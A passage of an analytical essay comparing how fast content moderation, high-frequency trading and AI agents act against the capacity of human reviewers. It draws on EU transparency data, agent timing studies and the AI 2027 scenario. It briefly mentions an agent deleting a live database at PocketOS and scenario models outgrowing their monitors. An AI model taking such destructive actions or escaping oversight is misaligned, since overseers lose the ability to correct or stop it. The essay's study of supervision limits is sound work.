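Marketplaces account for most of this volume. Google Shopping removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a personal site built on the Commission's data. The eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025 (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*). Checking each of those for 20 seconds would take about 800 people on duty around the clock.

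The counts are unreliable. In their separate transparency reports for the same six months, the platforms listed about 794 million decisions they had made on their own initiative under their own terms. For YouTube's user content, the database lists 170,000 such decisions, but the company's report lists 30 million.

Reports of automation are also unreliable. The Commission's site lists 43% of all decisions as fully automated. But X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, even though it made them almost instantly after the content appeared. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own reports but marked no database entries as fully automated.

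YouTube reported 6,024 moderators. If they had done nothing but check its 78 million decisions on EU videos and advertisements in those six months, they would have had nearly five minutes for each. YouTube doesn't say whether they also cover other countries, but they probably do. Finding violations is the harder job, and these figures leave out much of that work because the database records only what platforms restricted, not what they examined and left up.

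The database also leaves out recommendations, but the platforms' user counts give a minimum number. The eight social media platforms reported a total of 1.5 billion monthly users in the EU, counting a person once for each platform they use. If each user saw one page a month, the platforms would choose the contents of 35,000 pages a minute, and checking each page for 20 seconds would take nearly 12,000 people at a time. The real number of pages must be far higher, because many people use these services every day. Some user counts look inflated, though. For example, YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

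### Samples, appeals and audits

A reviewer can estimate how often these decisions are wrong by checking a small random sample. Checking 1,000 decisions for 20 seconds each takes less than a working day. If 4% of the sampled decisions are wrong, the true error rate is probably within about 1 percentage point of 4%, even for a system that makes 21 million decisions a day.

Article 42 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy measures for their automated moderation in each official EU language. These include precision, the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. Facebook reported 96% precision and 52% recall, so its system missed nearly half of the rule-breaking items.

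YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content but a recall of 0.15%. Both figures can be true, because when violations are rare, a system that flags almost nothing is right most of the time even though it misses nearly every violation. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, but Trujillo and colleagues question whether the company calculated the two recall figures in comparable ways.

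Appeals are another check. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 50 million (30%), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026). The error rate across all decisions is probably lower, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. Article 20 of the DSA forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone, so a person has to be involved. The largest platforms must also assess their risks each year, including those from their recommender systems (Article 34), and pay for an independent annual audit (Article 37).

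Outsiders can check much less, because the database leaves out the content they would need to judge whether a removal was right. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements refer to the platform's own terms rather than a law. Platforms can also submit records late. X typically took 31 days to submit a decision, and TikTok nearly 18.

### How the systems differ

| System | Speed of one action | Volume | Value of one action | Can someone undo it? |
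|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast share trading (London, 2015) | Reaction in as little as 29 microseconds | 51 million messages a day | About £2 for an average race | Rarely. Exchanges cancel only clearly erroneous trades |
| Content moderation (EU, 2026) | Not reported reliably | 21 million restrictions a day | Usually one post or product listing | Yes, on appeal, but not the lost audience or sales |
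| Recommendations (eight platforms, EU) | While a page loads | At least 50 million pages a day | Tiny, though the effects may add up | The next page can differ, but the user has seen the first |
| AI agents | About 5 seconds for a typical coding step, 5 to 31 actions a minute on a screen | More than 32 million decisions a day at Anthropic | From nothing to a company's whole database | Usually. Claude judged 0.8% of calls irreversible |

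One agent is much slower than a trading computer, but large numbers of agents already match the volume of the older systems. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, while all 367 platforms in the EU's database reported about 650 million in an average month. The two counts are similar in size but measure different things.

The larger difference is how much a single action can matter. One trade or removed post matters little, so operators can limit the total and check a sample. Most of an agent's calls matter even less, but one may delete a live database. A reviewer who sampled 1% of the calls at PocketOS would have had a 1% chance of picking the deletion, and would have seen it too late to stop it.

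Limits carry over to agents better than sampling does. An access key that couldn't delete live data would have stopped the request at PocketOS no matter how fast the agent sent it. But limits are harder to write for agents, because a broker can express most of its risk in dollars, while an agent can do harm by deleting a file, emailing a customer or publishing a report. The stop button in the EU's AI Act is closer to a kill function than to a limit, because somebody has to decide to use it.

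### Agents that trade or moderate

An agent that decides each trade with a model call can trade no faster than the call. During one typical coding step, the fastest trading firms of 2015 could have reacted about 170,000 times. Such an agent couldn't win a latency race, but it could trade on slower opportunities, such as those arising from a company's annual report. A person would then have about as much time to check each order as they would to check any other agent's actions.

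But the agent doesn't have to place each order itself. It can write a trading program, as the agents in Zhao's experiments wrote programs to play games, or hand a large order to a broker's software. Knight's system turned 212 orders into 4 million trades. An agent making 2.5 calls a minute could send 212 orders in 85 minutes, slowly enough for one person to approve each one. Those approvals would not have prevented Knight's loss, because the customers' orders were fine. A check on the orders leaving the last piece of software before the market would have caught the fault, and the SEC criticized Knight for not having one.

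Moderation depends less on the speed of each decision because a platform can judge many items at once. If a model took 5 seconds per item, about 1,200 simultaneous calls could match the 14,700 decisions a minute recorded in the EU's database. Platforms would need many more calls to examine the content they leave up. Moderating agents could therefore reach the volume of today's systems even at 5 seconds per item, and a person could follow any one of them but not all 1,200.

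## Will future agents outrun human supervision?

One person can follow one of today's agents but not 1,200 of them, and the gap could widen if agents take each step faster, companies run more agents at once, or agents work for longer before anyone looks. Faster steps and more agents mainly raise the supervision load. Longer runs mainly affect the time test, because nobody sees an early mistake until the run ends.

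### How fast models write

Specialised chips now let models write more than ten times as fast as those in TraceLab, which wrote a median of 34 to 47 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* describes a smaller version of its coding model that writes over 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post on Cerebras's blog, gives a speed of up to 750 tokens a second for one of OpenAI's larger models, which selected customers could use from August. By Er's comparison, that is 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both speeds were reported by companies that sell the faster models or the chips they run on.

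Ordinary service is improving more slowly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which collects the vendors' figures, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than the previous version. Customers who pay double can get up to 2.5 times the normal speed. Alderson, a software developer, found in his blog post *Speed vs intelligence* that companies serve the same open-weight model at speeds from under 30 to 129 tokens a second. He thinks very good models could run at more than 500 tokens a second in 2027 at reasonable prices, partly because the memory in new chips is at least twice as fast.

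Alderson estimates that he can keep up with about 100 tokens a second by skimming. That would be 4,500 words of prose a minute, seven times Carver's speed for scanning. He is probably following the outline of the work and not its content.

### The limit that tools set

Because the tools take as long as before, the gain from a faster model follows a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

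Speed-up = 1 ÷ (tools' share of the time + model's share ÷ how many times faster the model gets)

In TraceLab, tools took 59.8% of the agents' working time, so even a model that answered instantly would make the work at most 1.7 times as fast. The average pace would then rise from 2.5 tool calls a minute to about 4.2, and the load from checking every call for 20 seconds would rise from 0.83 to 1.4 minutes of checking per minute of agent work. A model that wrote 12 times as fast, roughly what 750 tokens a second would mean for Codex, would make the work 1.6 times as fast.

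Alderson makes the same point with rough numbers. In his example, the model takes 40 seconds of a 65-second turn, the tools take 15 and the person's review takes 10. If the model were five times as fast, the turn would take 33 seconds. That is only about twice as fast, and the person's share of the turn would double from 15% to 30%.

The 1.7 limit applies to total hours, which a few long builds and tests dominate. In the median request, the model writes for 28.8 seconds and the tools run for 0.3 seconds. If the model wrote 12 times as fast, a request with those times would take 2.7 seconds and could include two tool calls. Yan's participants needed about 8 seconds to judge one action, so both calls would finish before a person had judged the first.

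Each step includes a wait before the model starts writing, and faster writing doesn't shorten it. Zhu and colleagues estimate this wait at 3.1 seconds per step for Codex. A median Codex step has 184 tokens, which take another 3 seconds to write. At 750 tokens a second, writing them would take a quarter of a second, but the whole step would still take 3.4 seconds, a bit over half as long as before.

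Companies are also trying to shorten the wait. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI halved the time to the first token and cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%. If the wait in TraceLab also halved, a median Codex step would take about 1.8 seconds, and an agent could complete roughly 30 steps a minute until it called a slow tool.

### What would lift the limit

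Calls that last more than a minute account for about half of the agents' working time in TraceLab. If developers made those calls twice as fast, a model that responded instantly could speed up the work 2.9 times. If the slow calls disappeared, the same model could speed up the work 11 times, to nearly 30 calls a minute. Checking each call for 20 seconds would then take almost 10 minutes for every minute of work.

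That is an extreme case. Some calls are slow because a person has to answer a question. Alderson reports that developers' machines have almost stopped getting faster because demand from AI companies has pushed up hardware prices. Faster tools don't always save time. GPT-6 Astra took longer with a screen that responded sooner.

Agents can also call the model less often. Steps in TraceLab average only 1.2 tool calls, and Zhu and colleagues suggest putting more tool calls into each step or fusing several into one. This would save time, as Astra's batches of clicks do, but it would give a supervisor fewer chances to interrupt.

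Approval is another delay that engineers can remove. For the Codex calls that Zhu and colleagues could time exactly, the tool was not running for 18.6% of the time between the request and the result. They suspect that approvals explain some of this gap, and one of their suggestions is faster automatic approval. As the rest of the loop speeds up, waiting for a person to click "approve" will take up a larger share of the total time.

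Faster models matter less for the time test. A model that writes ten times as fast would not have shortened the deletion at PocketOS by much, because another company's computers carried it out. Faster models could shorten a long attack much more. If OpenAI's agents had worked ten times as fast at every stage, they would have spent about six hours inside Hugging Face instead of two and a half days. OpenAI's responders took almost six hours to act on the July alert.

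### More agents at once

Few companies publish how many agents they run, so growth in computing power is the best available guide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. It has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023 (Epoch AI, 2026).

If the number of agents grew at the same rate, the 30,000 that Anthropic ran at once in August 2026 would become 75,000 a year later. Spending 20 seconds checking each of the 0.8% of calls that can't be undone would then take 500 people on duty instead of 200. After three years, 200 people could check only one call in 2,000, and the company would have to trust a filter with the rest.

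The number of AI agents could grow faster than the supply of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading AI company will spend only 6% of its computing power on running agents for its own research in 2027. Such a company could double its agents overnight by moving another 6% of its computing power from other work. Smaller and more efficient models would also let the same chips run more agents.

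If the same few people have to supervise more agents, they take longer to respond to each alert, although no single action becomes harder to stop.

### Longer runs

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much an agent can do alone. It is the length of task that a model succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. It is easy to misread as the time an agent runs, but a model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 40 minutes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses the horizon as a measure of capability, alongside scores on mathematics tests.

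The time horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The Opus 4.6 figure is therefore the latest one clearly within the range METR can measure. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from three to just over four months.

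Agents' running times have grown much less than their time horizons. In the month when METR's table listed a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the median Claude Code turn still lasted about 45 seconds, and only the longest turns had grown much.

If unattended runs get longer, a person who reviews the work at the end will find mistakes later, perhaps too late to undo them. An agent that makes a bad change in the first minute of a 45-minute run can build on it for 44 minutes, and in an overnight run it can do so for eight hours. Longer runs also raise the fan-out, and faster models make more calls in each run. At 4.2 calls a minute, a 45-minute run would contain about 190 calls to review instead of 112.

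### The speed multipliers in AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of a large speed gap is AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published with several co-authors in April 2025. In March 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day, so they read only a small part of its output and weaker models monitor the rest. By September, the company runs 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4. These think about 50 times as fast as people, so they do about a year of thinking each week.

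In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication. The published timeline was not the team's median forecast, though they still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. In July 2025 they pushed back their median for a superhuman programmer by a year and a half.

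The scenario's multipliers compare how fast a model writes with how fast a person thinks, which one of its charts sets at 10 words a second. At three quarters of a word per token, 30 times human speed is 400 tokens a second and 50 times is about 670. According to its vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed both speeds by August 2026, writing 750 tokens a second for a few customers.

Running hundreds of thousands of copies at that speed is much harder. The *Compute Forecast* estimates that 1,000 of the specialised chips it expects in 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. In the second case, each copy would be 30 times as fast, but together the copies would produce about a fifteenth as much text.

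An agent that writes 30 times as fast as a person thinks also may not act 30 times as fast, because it has to wait for its tools. With the tools in TraceLab, even an instant model would be only 1.7 times as fast as today's agents. The scenario partly accounts for such limits. Its large force of programmers speeds up progress in algorithms only fourfold in March 2027, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns from adding programmers.

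Its assumption about longer tasks looks early. It projected that if the time-horizon trend kept accelerating, AI could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person years. If the horizon starts at 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach about 128 hours, or three working weeks, a year later and a working year in mid-2028, both at a 50% success rate. The 16 hours is a lower bound, though, and the doubling time could shorten.

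The scenario's claim about checking is its least speculative part, because a day's output from the agents in TraceLab would already take about three and a half days to read. In the scenario, the model also knows more about its field than most of the people checking it, which would make their work harder at any speed.

### Ten million times faster

*Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, by AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a much larger gap. Critch shows people a slow-motion video in which humans barely move, and asks them to imagine advanced AI that decides and acts 10 million times faster than we do. He suggests that humans would look like plants or rocks to such an AI. He tried the comparison on about 30 people, and the half who saw the video seemed to spend more time thinking of their own ways that things could go wrong.

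The 10 million figure is the ratio between how often a transistor can switch, roughly a billion times a second, and how often a brain cell can fire, roughly a hundred. But a model needs a huge number of transistor operations to write one token. At 750 tokens a second, a model writes about 140 times as fast as an average adult reads and, by the measure in AI 2027, 56 times as fast as a person thinks. By that measure, 10 million is too high by a factor of about 180,000.

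Several commenters made similar objections. One suggested that 100 times was a plausible figure and that most of the argument would still hold even then. The fastest models now write at about that speed. Another commenter calculated from the frame rates that the video is slowed down only about 26 times, so even a gap that small makes people look almost still.

Critch's comparison included actions, where the objections are stronger. One commenter pointed out that a drone moving 100 times as fast would need 10,000 times the energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Others noted that an AI that needs people to do things has to wait for them. Someone replied that it could talk to thousands of people at once and give each its full attention. That advantage comes from numbers as well as speed, and companies can already buy it.

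### Speed or numbers?

The number of agents may come to matter more than their speed, partly because a faster agent still has to wait for its tools. Adding agents avoids most of this waiting, since each can run its own tests on its own copy of a project. Faster agents also cost more. Alderson has not come across anyone who uses the earlier fast modes from OpenAI and Anthropic for daily work, which he attributes to their price, and he doubts that demand for speed will keep growing past a certain point. Because running agents faster reduces the total text the same chips can produce, a company with many separate tasks has good reason to run more agents instead.

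Faster agents can reduce the number of agents one person keeps busy. If the mean request in TraceLab shrank from 4.3 minutes to 2.6 and the gaps between requests stayed the same, this number would fall from 1.5 to 1.3. Developers would have to give their agents longer tasks to keep it at 1.5.

Better chips and smaller models increase both the number of copies a company can run and their speed. The *Compute Forecast* predicts that the leading company will double its copies from 300,000 to 600,000 during 2027 while their speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens a second, partly because the best model will shrink to a fifth of its size. Cheaper, faster models would also make it worthwhile to give agents small jobs that people now do themselves.

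Both the number of agents and their speed will probably grow. The number of agents would probably add more to reviewers' workload, while speed would matter most in short requests. If the number of agents grew to 2.5 times its current level in a year and each worked 1.6 times as fast, the workload would quadruple. The 100 agents that took up two thirds of one reviewer's time would become 250 agents that needed nearly three reviewers. To keep the workload unchanged, the share of calls sent to a person would have to fall from 0.8% to 0.2%.

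Monitoring software can scale up with the agents, while human reviewers can't. The *Compute Forecast* sets aside 2% to 4% of the company's computing power for monitoring, which it assumes would be enough for a model that needs much less compute to check about half of all the text. But in the scenario, Agent-3 finds Agent-4 harder to oversee as Agent-4 gets smarter, and eventually can't understand its internal reasoning. Slowing Agent-4 down would not make that reasoning easier to understand.
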